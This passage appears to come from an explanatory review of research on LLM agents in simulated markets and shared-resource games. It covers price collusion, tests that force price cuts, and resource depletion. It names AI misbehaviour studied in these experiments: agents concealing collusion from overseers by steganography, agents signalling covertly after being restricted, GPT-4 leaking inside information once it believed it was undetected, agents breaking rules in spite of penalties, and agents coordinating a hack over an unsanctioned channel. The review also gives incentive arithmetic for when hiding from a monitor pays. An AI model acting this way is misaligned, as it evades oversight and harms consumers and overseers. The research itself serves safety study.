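Market division normally hurts customers because each firm can charge a monopoly price for its own product. It is doubtful that this happened here. In the demand formula that *Institutional AI* gives, the price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity. The outcomes for each product then work out as follows:

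| | Low-cost firm makes | Other firm makes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 47 | 27 | 63 |
| Monopoly by the low-cost firm | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Division at 80 and 5 | 80 | 5 | 57.5 |

With 80 and 5, customers would pay less than under competition. The agents did specialise, but they produced so much that they lost the benefit of dividing the market. Some specialisation is also efficient, since each firm makes what it can make cheaply. Lin and colleagues observed a lopsided split of production, but one would also want to see prices above the competitive level before calling it collusion.

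### Prompts written by an optimiser

People wrote the prompts in the experiments described so far, but companies increasingly let a language model improve an agent's prompt automatically. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested how this affects pricing. Two sellers running on GPT-5.2 competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. An optimiser, also a language model, then read the records and rewrote the strategic advice that both sellers shared. Tian instructed it to keep the advice general and not to use it to pass secrets.

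After three such revisions, the sellers priced more steadily, and each one's profit moved closer to its share under monopoly (p = 0.03). The same happened in four markets not used in the optimisation. Total profit didn't change significantly. The sellers had charged more than the competitive price from the start, so the revisions mainly kept those high prices steadier and spread the profit more evenly.

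Tian reads the improved prompts as instructions for tacit coordination. The prompts recommend keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, avoiding equal prices and raising prices when the rival's price drifts up. But a retailer that wasn't trying to collude could follow all of this advice. The final version even favours being clearly cheaper than the market leader, which two sellers can't both do. So although steadier prices were observed, the prompts' coordinating purpose is Tian's interpretation.

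The set-up also gave the optimiser more power than any single competitor has. It had access to both sellers' private records, optimised for their combined profit and gave both the same advice. This is more like two shops hiring the same consultant than two shops improving their prompts separately. Shops do share consultants and software suppliers, so the finding is relevant, but it doesn't show that separate optimisers would produce the same outcome.

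### Does telling agents not to collude work?

The easiest safeguard would be to forbid collusion in the prompt, though an owner might think this unnecessary. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it wouldn't and that doing so would be illegal and unethical. The pricing runs show that such an assurance is unreliable.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* examines the effect of telling agents not to collude. The researchers told agents to maximise profit, then added that they must avoid "both intentional and tacit collusion". Further versions added Wikipedia's definition of a cartel or a warning about fines. The table gives the average price and the profit index for the small DeepSeek model and for GPT-5.4. As before, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

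| Instruction | DeepSeek model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 (44%) | 1.55 (20%) |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 (19%) | 1.47 (0%) |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 (1%) | 1.47 (0%) |
| The same, with a warning about fines | 1.96 (21%) | 1.47 (0%) |

With the small model, the ban made customers pay more than before, and more than when the researchers explicitly told the agents to collude (1.78). But the sellers also earned less. With the definition of a cartel in the prompt, they charged more than a monopolist would and made roughly the competitive profit. This looks more like confusion than a cartel, and the researchers say the extra text made the model less rational. The paper's headline claim that collusion persists when prompts forbid it therefore fits the small model's results poorly and GPT-5.4's not at all.

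GPT-5.4's perfect score may not mean that the ban made it compete, because the researchers began each run with an invented round in which both sellers charged within 0.05 of the competitive price. An agent that responded to the ban by leaving its price unchanged would have ended up at 1.47 without competing. Starting the sellers near the monopoly price would show whether the ban makes them cut prices or only stops them from raising prices.

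*Institutional AI* tested a written ban in the two-product market, using several more recent models and 90 runs for each version of the rules. The agents divided the market severely in 50% of runs without the ban and 44% with it, but the effect varied widely by model. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ban reduced market division between two Grok-4 Fast agents from 3.2 to 2.4, but increased it between two GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.9 to 3.6. A company therefore can't assume that a ban that restrains one model will restrain another.

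Results on oversight are also mixed. Ren and colleagues report that regulatory oversight reduced collusion in the double auctions, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. When the small DeepSeek model was told that the government was monitoring its behaviour, its profit index fell from 44% to 28%, though with 20 runs the difference could be due to chance. Telling it that the government was monitoring its thoughts had no effect on the index.

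The results disagree most on fines. In the position paper, another copy of the DeepSeek model acted as a warden that could fine the two sellers, and the index fell only from 44% to 39%. In *Institutional AI*, a fixed program issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions, and severe market division fell to 6% of runs. The size of the fines probably explains much of this difference. The warden was told to intervene as little as possible and took about 4% of the sellers' profits, although pricing above the competitive level had raised those profits by about 23%. The fixed program took between 35% and 100% of a round's profit.

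However, the fixed program fined the agents for specialisation and concentration, the same two measures that *Institutional AI* used to score collusion. The agents clearly responded to the fines. It is harder to say whether their customers paid any less, because firms in this market can divide the products between them and still charge less than the competitive price.

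## Is anyone enforcing these cartels, and would they survive in real markets?

Suppose two shops each charge 1.81 when competition would bring the price down to 1.47. They may be running a cartel, or they may both be pricing badly. A cartel is a pattern of reactions to price cuts, so a record of prices and profits can't reveal one if neither shop cuts its price.

Tran and Yu tested for these reactions by forcing agents to cheat with a price cut. Calvano and colleagues had already done this with Q-learning programs, which behave predictably once they have finished learning. Language models answer partly at random, so a rival's price might change after a forced cut for unrelated reasons.

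### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu's solution was to compare two copies of the same market:

1. Pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will shape its later answers.
2. In the copy, replace one agent's next price with a lower one for a single round.
3. Let both versions continue, with all agents choosing freely again.
4. Compare the rival's prices in the two versions.

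Because both versions use the same random numbers, the rival should behave identically in both until the cut changes its input. When Tran and Yu ran the comparison without a cut, 94–98% of answers matched for a model they ran on their own machines. Only 23–45% matched for a model they reached through OpenAI's service, which makes those results noisier but doesn't bias them.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the test forces one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut. If it charges 1.81 in both, it hasn't responded.

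In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, each seller earns about 0.33 a round when both charge 1.81. If one seller cheats by cutting its price, it earns about 0.37 in that round. Suppose the cheat returns to 1.81 in the next round. If the rival matches the cut in that round, the cheat earns only 0.23, so it loses more than it gained. If the rival stays at 1.81, the cheat earns 0.33 again and keeps the extra 0.04.

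A partial response is harder to interpret. Even a seller that cares only about the current round will lower its price a little when its rival does, because its own most profitable price has fallen. In this market, it would match 29–44% of a cut, so it would lower its price by 0.05 to 0.08 in response to the 0.18 cut in the example. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than this and the rival's cut isn't clearly profitable.

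They added three checks:

- Agents with no reason to punish. Tran and Yu told some agents to care only about the current round. Qwen3-32B, an open model, followed cuts by more than the baseline, but so did the version with these instructions. Its response was therefore poor evidence of a strategy.
- A change of currency. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten shouldn't change how competitive a market is. But an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost looks competitive when the competitive markup is 0.47 and absurdly cheap when it is 4.73. If the result changes with the currency, a fixed habit is probably responsible.
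- Known punishers. Q-learners in the pricing game cut their prices by 1.3 times the forced cut. A language model with instructions to punish cut its price by 1.72 times the forced cut. Cheating lost money in both cases, so the test can detect punishment when it exists.

### What agents learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train language models as sellers. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, against three kinds of rival. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10% price cut.

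| Rival in training | Price that two copies charge | Response to the cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | None | No |
| A seller that copies its last price | 2.00 | None | Yes |
| A seller that often cheats | 2.00 in most runs | Usually a full match | No in four of nine runs |

Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to charge 0.50 above their cost, whatever their rivals charged. The copies never cheated systematically, so training never rewarded an agent for watching its rival's price.

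The seller that copies the agent's last price plays tit-for-tat, so it punishes every price cut but never makes the first one. The agent learned to keep its price high but had no chance to learn how to respond when a rival undercuts it. When two such agents met, each behaved as if the other would punish a price cut, though neither would have. Tran and Yu describe these agents as deterred.

The cheating seller normally charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half of all rounds. Agents trained against it learned to match the cuts because matching paid off in the next round. In the main example, two copies of a matching agent earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and two deterred agents earned 1.50 times at almost the same prices. Only the matching pair could enforce those prices.

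Even that enforcement was weak. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though they were matched, because 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so a small joint reduction raises profits. In three of the nine runs, the copies kept the price high, but a 10% cut was still profitable. In another two, they fell into a price war. With only nine runs, the true share of training runs that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

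A deliberate price war would have stopped the cheating seller for ten rounds and earned the agent more than matching did. The agent didn't learn this in any of the nine runs, because in each run it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the agent on the result, it learned the strategy in all four runs, though mostly for the situations in which they had forced it. Q-learners discovered the strategy unaided in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience. The failure of these small models therefore gives little reassurance about larger models that train for longer or explore more.

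### What prompted agents do and what they write

Most businesses would prompt an existing model rather than train their own. Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models in the pricing game, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It fully matched a 10% cut, but a version told to consider only the current round did not. However, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level.

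These results also weaken an earlier argument that agents punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues found that their agents' prices tended to follow the rival's previous price, as they would if agents punished cuts. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a model they had told to ignore the future. However, they didn't test GPT-4, the main model in the earlier study, so its high prices may still have depended on punishment. Their test would also miss an agent that forgives a single cut but punishes repeated ones.

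The agents' written answers were a poor predictor of whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its answers and did retaliate, but some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs and never did.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied this gap in nine models. They used a language model to extract causal claims from each agent's reasoning, such as the claim that a rival's price affects the agent's own profit, and compared these claims with statistical patterns in the market record. They then compared each agent's stated attitude, cooperative or competitive, with whether it priced above or below its rival's last price.

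Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and openly stated its intent to cooperate. Its profit index was 98% in markets with two sellers and 36% in markets with three. GPT-5 made the most accurate causal claims, and its index was 56% with two sellers. Across the nine models, accurate reasoning had no clear relationship with collusion, though nine models are too few to rule one out.

With two sellers, Sonnet's causal claims fitted the record worse than those of almost any other model, but this may be partly an artefact of stable prices. In one run that Lee and Park plot, three Sonnet sellers settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. When prices barely move, a statistical analysis can detect few reactions, even if sellers would retaliate fiercely against a price cut. Lee and Park recommend checking market outcomes and testing agents with hypothetical moves by a competitor,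 which is close to what Tran and Yu did. Ren and colleagues similarly rank an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence, below stress tests and re-runs of its decisions.

### When sellers differ

Most of these experiments use identical agents, but real competitors buy different software, give it different goals and have different data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested such differences using DeepSeek-R1 models, with ten runs per condition. The patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95 and the impatient ones had a discount factor of 0.

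| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | 1.47 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

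The last three percentages differ from the paper's (36%, 11% and 3%) because the paper compares every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers enter. With the right benchmarks, adding a fourth and fifth seller still lowers prices considerably, but the five sellers, which never settled on a common price, were not close to full competition.

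The effect of patience only partly fits the theory. A seller with a discount factor of 0 ignores future profits, so it should always undercut, yet prices stayed above the competitive level. In the run that the paper plots, the impatient seller charged about 1.60 against its rival's 1.65, although about 1.55 would have earned it slightly more in that round. Enforcement can't explain why it didn't cut its price further.

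Hiding one seller's prices from the other should weaken collusion because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. If a rival detects undercutting with probability ρ in each round, then with the payoffs from the table in the first section, the discount factor that grim trigger needs rises from 5/9 to 5/(5 + 4ρ). It is about 0.71 if the rival notices half of all cuts, and 1, which no seller reaches, if the rival never notices. In the experiment, the seller without price data stayed at about 1.60 while the other undercut it at 1.55. This fits the theory, but the seller without price data also had no high price to copy, and the experiment included no forced price cuts that could separate the two explanations.

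Using models of different sizes hardly lowered prices, though the agents took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different ones. Once the smaller model settled on 1.80–1.85, the larger one moved to 1.75, low enough to take some of the smaller model's customers without starting a price war.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 36% when the agents differed in patience and 42% when they had different data. The researchers count this as weaker collusion, but all three prices were above the monopoly price of 1.92, so buyers would have paid less to a cartel that charged the monopoly price. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, far below the competitive level. The agents priced too low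 as well as too high, which suggests that the high prices were partly due to poor pricing.

### Markets that mix several developers' models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* put four sellers in each market and varied which developers' models ran them. It used the cheapest model from each of Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at its minimum, and ran each mixture 20 times for 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column shows the buyers' position on a scale from 0% (a perfect cartel) to 100% (full competition).

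| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 69% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

Mixing models didn't reliably lower collusion. The profit index averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in unmixed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether Gemini was present seems to have mattered more. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude opened at 2.50. Both cut their prices over the first 30 rounds and then largely stopped, so markets that started high tended to end high. The evidence for any single mixture is fairly weak, since the study compared seven of them. The best-supported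 result is the fall in collusion with one seller of each kind, which was almost the same size in two separate batches of runs.

The model that raised the price profited less from it than its rival did. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers a profit index of 87%, against 59% for Gemini. Across the paired markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

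The agents also rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to 18%. An enforced cartel would have made these cuts unprofitable. But the study observed only undercuts the agents chose to make, which were often just a few cents, so a larger cut might have drawn a stronger response.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) is less reassuring about markets where sellers use different kinds of software than the first section's pairing of a language model with a trained Q-learner. In its experiments, language models earned high profits against learning algorithms that were still exploring. Against simple programs that undercut their rivals, the language models set high prices, and the programs responded to them. So a competition authority can't assume that a mix of software will keep prices low.

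### Why the cause of a high price matters

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that policy should focus on outcomes because high prices harm buyers whatever produces them. Authorities can't read executives' minds either, and they pursue cartels by looking at conduct. The argument is right about measuring harm. Someone looking only for cartel enforcement among the sellers would have missed the market with four GPT sellers, which left buyers worse off than a cartel would have, even though the sellers earned less than they would have under competition.

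But the cause still determines which remedy will work, as the two pairs of trained agents that both charged 2.00 show. In the deterred pair, a shop that tries a 10% discount earns more, so getting owners to test lower prices would probably bring the price down. In the pair that matches price cuts, the same test can lose money and convince the owner that the high price was right. A delay before sellers see each other's prices would help against the matching pair, because a shop that undercut its rival could keep the extra customers for longer. It would not affect the deterred pair, because those agents ignore each other's prices.

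## When does it pay agents to hide their coordination?

If two shops' agents coordinate to keep prices high and nobody is checking, they have no reason to hide it. They do have a reason when an overseer reads their messages and penalises them for agreeing on prices. The agents can then stop coordinating or continue in a way the overseer doesn't notice.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to formalise this problem for large generative models. Secret collusion is collusion that agents conceal from an overseer. The paper focuses on concealment by steganography, which means hiding a message inside communication that looks innocent.

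In this setting, several agents work side by side, each with its own objective. Every subgroup has a channel in which each member sees every message and knows that the others see it too. An overseer, which can be a person, a program or both, watches continuously. The weakest overseers only read the channels, while stronger ones can also inspect the agents' internal states or insert messages. The agents may encrypt their messages only if the overseer can decrypt them.

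### A goal with conditions attached

Motwani and colleagues divide an agent's objective into a main goal, *g*, and conditions on how the agent reaches it, *h*. A trading agent's main goal might be a valuable portfolio, on condition that it commits no fraud. The agent's total score is *g* + *h*. They then make two assumptions:

- Collusion serves the main goal, so *g* is higher when the agents collude. It is equally high whether they collude openly or in secret.
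- Only detected collusion is penalised, so *h* is lower under open collusion but the same under hidden collusion as under honest play.

Hidden collusion then scores highest, because it combines the higher *g* with the higher *h*. Suppose two sellers' agents trade on a platform whose operator deducts 6 points for any price agreement it notices:

| | Main goal | Conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
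| Honest play | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Open collusion | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Hidden collusion | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The paper also ranks open collusion below honest play, which requires the further assumption that the penalty is larger than the gain from colluding (here 6 points against 3). If the operator deducted only 2 points, open collusion would score 6 and the agents could gain by ignoring the overseer.

Agents can learn to hide their coordination without wanting to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains both agents to maximise their total score. Runs in which they coordinate score 2 if the overseer notices and 8 if it doesn't. Training reinforces whatever the agents did in the runs that scored 8, even if the overseer missed the coordination by luck. The developer wanted no collusion but rewarded the absence of detected collusion, and Motwani and colleagues point out that optimising for a badly specified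 objective like this can be enough to produce hidden collusion.

Agents must try hidden collusion before training can reinforce it. The small models that Tran and Yu trained missed a profitable price war because they had hardly ever tried one. Covert coordination may be even harder to find by accident, since two agents must hit on compatible behaviour at the same time.

### How likely must detection be?

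The inequality leaves out the chance that the overseer sees through hidden collusion. The paper doesn't calculate the effect of that chance, but the example can illustrate it. If the overseer detects hidden collusion with probability *q*, and the penalty is still 6, the expected score is 8 − 6*q*. Hiding beats honest play only while

8 − 6*q* > 5,

which means while *q* is below 1/2. In general, the threshold is the gain from colluding divided by the penalty, here 3/6. Doubling the penalty to 12 would lower the threshold to 1/4. If detection also cost the agents the 3 points they had gained, the expected score would be 8 − 9*q* and the threshold 1/3.

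An overseer doesn't have to catch every hidden message. Suppose each one has an independent 10% chance of exposing the agents. After seven messages, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, and the agents would score higher by playing honestly.

Concealment may also make coordination less effective. Motwani and colleagues assume that hidden collusion serves the main goal as well as open collusion, but note that steganography generally reduces how much information a channel can carry. If hidden collusion scored 6 on the main goal instead of 8, agents would benefit from hiding only while *q* was below 1/6.

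### Why covert partners need something in common

A message with a second meaning is useless unless the receiver knows that meaning and the sender can count on it. *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Schroeder de Witt, 2023) illustrates the problem with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape but can talk only through a warden. Their advantage is that they committed a crime together and could exchange a secret key beforehand. If they agreed on anything in plain words through the warden, the warden would know it too.

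Agents coordinate best when they have common knowledge, meaning that each knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In practice, they can often coordinate with less, such as a good chance that the others will draw the same conclusion.

Copies of one AI model have had the same training, so the same choice may stand out to all of them even if they have never exchanged a message. An overseer built on that model would have had the same training too, which could help it recognise what the agents are doing. But a developer would have to check that the overseer wasn't treating copies of itself leniently.

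### What tests of ability have found

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills that covert coordination requires. The models' abilities were limited but rose with their general capability, sometimes in sudden jumps. Even GPT-4, the strongest, did poorly on the most demanding tasks. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of the time. They also warned that, as models improve, colluding agents may gain an advantage over an equally capable overseer.

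Those models are now several generations old. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged it unlikely that Claude Opus 4.6 could covertly pass complex plans to other copies of itself. Much of the evidence was indirect. The model seemed too weak at reasoning without writing down its steps. Anthropic also expected that the model's output generally contained no coded content, but said it had no direct evidence for this.

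Anthropic also looked for collusion among the Claude models it used to grade and monitor other Claude models. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and ran small tests in which a misaligned monitor might have overlooked another copy's misconduct. They found no warning signs, though an earlier Claude model did most of the grading in those tests. In August 2026, Anthropic still considered strong covert abilities unlikely in its newer models.

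This is more reassuring about elaborate sabotage than about cartels, because an agreement to keep a price high contains far less information than a complex plan.

### How agents respond to an overseer

Even an agent with the necessary skills may not weigh gains against penalties as the example supposes. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), using a simulated metals market with a competitive price of $90, where five sellers could message one another over 30 rounds. In some sessions, the prompt warned that sellers found colluding would lose their trading licences. An overseer agent read the messages. If it judged them highly collusive, the researchers limited all the sellers to very short messages from then on. In other sessions, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy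 profit margins.

| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Neither | $90.52 |
| Overseer | $86.24 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Both | $96.16 |

The overseer lowered prices, but the sellers didn't calculate like the agents in the example. They began by discussing prices openly despite the warning, and some kept trying to signal to one another after the limit took effect. One seller planned to gauge the others' views "without signaling collusion or price fixing", which looks like an attempt at concealment. Because the limit also removed much of the sellers' means of coordinating, we can't tell from the experiment how much the threat alone deterred them.

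Pressure from the chief executive overwhelmed the effect of the overseer. The incentive argument can explain this if the threat of decommissioning made profit matter more. In the example, if collusion raised the main goal's score to 12, even agents certain to be caught would score 6 by colluding, compared with 5 by playing honestly. But Agrawal and colleagues suggest that each seller under pressure may simply have been more reluctant to lower its price.

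Collusion may not have served the sellers' main goal. Sellers who could exchange messages asked for higher prices, but their total profit averaged about $451 a session, compared with $613 for sellers who couldn't. This difference could be due to chance.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examines what happens when a penalty is introduced after agents have begun to collude. Two agents each checked a piece of code, then accepted or rejected the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, but the logs were far too long to send through the channel between them. Accepting without the complete log still usually earned 10 points, and pairs came to break the rule by accepting each other's work.

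Cahyono then deducted 10 points for every such acceptance. Without an explanation, the deduction had no significant effect on any of the three models tested. With an audit message that named the violation, joint acceptance fell from 83% of episodes to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only from 100% to 82% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 100% to 86% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Detection was certain here, but the penalty was no larger than the reward, so an agent confident in its partner's work had little to gain by rejecting it. A larger penalty might have worked better. But incentives can't explain the whole result, because the pairs still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes when Cahyono told them that rewards had stopped. Wiping both agents' memories ended the practice in every case.

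### Would agents that can collude in secret do so?

In the incentive argument, the main goal and the conditions are separate, and collusion lowers an agent's score only if it is detected. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that goals and conditions often can't be fully separated, for instance when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Such training might produce an agent that avoids collusion even when no one is watching. In the example, if colluding itself lowered the agent's score by more than 3 points, honest play would score higher even with no chance of detection.

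However, raters can mark down only what they notice, so the developer has to hope that the model will also show restraint when they wouldn't notice a violation. One of Motwani and colleagues' case studies suggests that it may not. They gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, told it not to share it and mentioned that an overseer was watching. The model refused to pass the information to a user until the researchers gave it reason to believe it could do so undetected. Its restraint therefore seems to have depended on the risk of being caught, but the researchers had supplied the means of concealment, and the model was dealing with a user rather than another agent.

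In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for an inclination to collude. Their agents worked in teams on tasks such as scheduling meetings, allocating software work and transferring hospital patients. The researchers gave two members of each team a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. For 11 of 19 models, the channel increased the pair's advantage over the rest of the team. This is weak evidence, because a channel with no effect would appear to help about half the models by chance. A language model that graded the conversations for collusion gave clearly higher scores for only 2 of the 19.

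When the researchers told the pairs to maximise their own joint reward, both counts rose to 15, so agents colluded much more readily when told to than on their own initiative. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but often chose non-collusive actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, since a private channel also gives the pair more room to communicate. But agents also use unauthorised channels outside such experiments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

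### Why hide at all?

Agents often don't need to hide their coordination. Sellers that watch each other's prices can keep them high without exchanging messages, and Cahyono's agents broke their rule openly. Secret collusion becomes more attractive when agents need messages to coordinate, for example to divide up a long list of customers, and someone penalises those messages.

Developers can accidentally give agents a reason to hide their collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes open collusion as the easiest kind to detect, but warns against training agents to avoid its signs, because this encourages tacit and hidden collusion. In the example, such training would penalise open collusion and leave the score for hidden collusion at 8. Developers can reduce this pressure by using the overseer to block deals or alert a person, and keeping its verdicts out of training.

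*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes overseers that have no stake in the agents' main reward and that track prices, bids and resource use as well as communication. Tracking what agents do makes collusion harder to hide, because they can't profit from it without changing their behavior. However, prices alone are often not enough to prove that a cartel exists.

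Removing agents' reason to break a rule avoids the problem of detecting violations. When Cahyono let complete logs through the channel and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding read the logs, and they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They could now earn their reward by following the rule, so they had nothing to gain from breaking it, secretly or openly.

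## Why do agents exhaust shared resources and sabotage one another?

In the lake example from the first section, the rule-maker wants the boats to limit their catch. The payoff table covered only one round, so it left out that fish breed. This month's catch determines how much the boats can take next month.

### How one extra ton empties a lake

Suppose five boats share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month the boats take their catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the boats take a total of 50 tons from a full lake, the other 50 double to 100, so each boat can catch 10 tons a month forever.

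If one boat takes 11 tons, 49 tons are left, which double to 98. For the lake to recover, the boats can take only 48 tons the next month instead of 50, and if they share the cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The boat that took the extra ton is still 0.6 tons ahead. The other four are 1.6 tons behind in total, so the group has lost a ton.

Every ton above the limit costs the group 2 tons a month later, and with *n* boats, each bears 2/*n* of that cost. A boat alone on the lake would lose 2 tons to gain 1, so it would leave the fish. With three or more boats, the extra ton pays for whoever takes it, and the temptation grows with the size of the group. If all five boats take 11 tons and none of them cuts back later, the lake is empty in the fourth month:

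| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left to breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each boat has then caught 39 tons. At 10 tons a month, it would have caught 120 in a year.

Fishers who meet every month could threaten to punish overfishing, much as sellers can punish undercutting. But the obvious punishment is to overfish in return, and if that empties the lake, the fish won't come back, whereas sellers can end a price war.

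### The first language models on the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated this lake with language-model agents. Their simulation, GovSim, also has a pasture and a river that factories pollute, both with the same arithmetic. Each month, five copies of one model privately choose how much to take, see what the others took, and then talk. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run survives if it lasts 12 months.

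Most of the 15 models failed. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%. Several smaller models used up the whole resource in the first month.

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from discussing their plans, overuse rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable catch. But these agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, survival fell from 53% to 33%.

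Piatti and colleagues blame poor foresight more than greed. Even when a model had no group to deal with, it chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. Agents survived four months longer on average when their notes included a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The researchers describe this as a form of moral reasoning that asks "what if everybody does that?", but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, so it may have helped mainly because they no longer had to calculate it.

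### Scarcity, unequal power and large groups

Newer models can often preserve a resource when there is plenty of it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 as households sharing an energy reserve that regrows like a fish stock. Each household could store its surplus, give some to the reserve, reduce its consumption or draw from the reserve. The households couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals, but the prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone.

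All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow as fast as the households needed energy. When demand was 20% above the fastest possible regrowth, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. At least 93% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the run, so the households were mostly reducing their own later supply.

They could have avoided this by consuming a little less or contributing more. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish households would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, but would drain it with one of 0.90. The models' behaviour resembled the second case, which could reflect either impatience or a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows.

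*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let agents from eight recent models write laws for their lake as short programs and vote on them. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round. When the lake could supply 50 units, the share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved was 75% with lawmaking and 52.5% without it, though the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the sustainable supply shrank to 28 units, enough for only four agents, 2.5% of runs with lawmaking succeeded. The agents often proposed expelling a member but then voted the proposal down.

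Unequal power can also lead agents to exhaust a resource that they would preserve as equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested six models in a similar game with four agents. When all agents had equal power, five of the six models, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved the shared pool in every run. This game was easier than the lake because it also paid agents for what they left in the pool. An agent that took 3 units earned 1 but lost 0.75 from its share of the remainder. When one agent could move last and take as much as it liked, average survival across the six models fell from 90% to 23%. GPT-5, which had preserved the pool in all five runs with equal power, lost it in all five.

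Large groups did badly too, as the lake example would suggest. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. In a commons game, users ended up with 91% of the best possible welfare in groups of four, but only 15% in groups of 64, where most had become selfish. Real users don't switch assistants so readily, so the simulation is better evidence that large groups push users towards selfishness than of how selfish real users would become.

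### Does stronger reasoning make agents more selfish?

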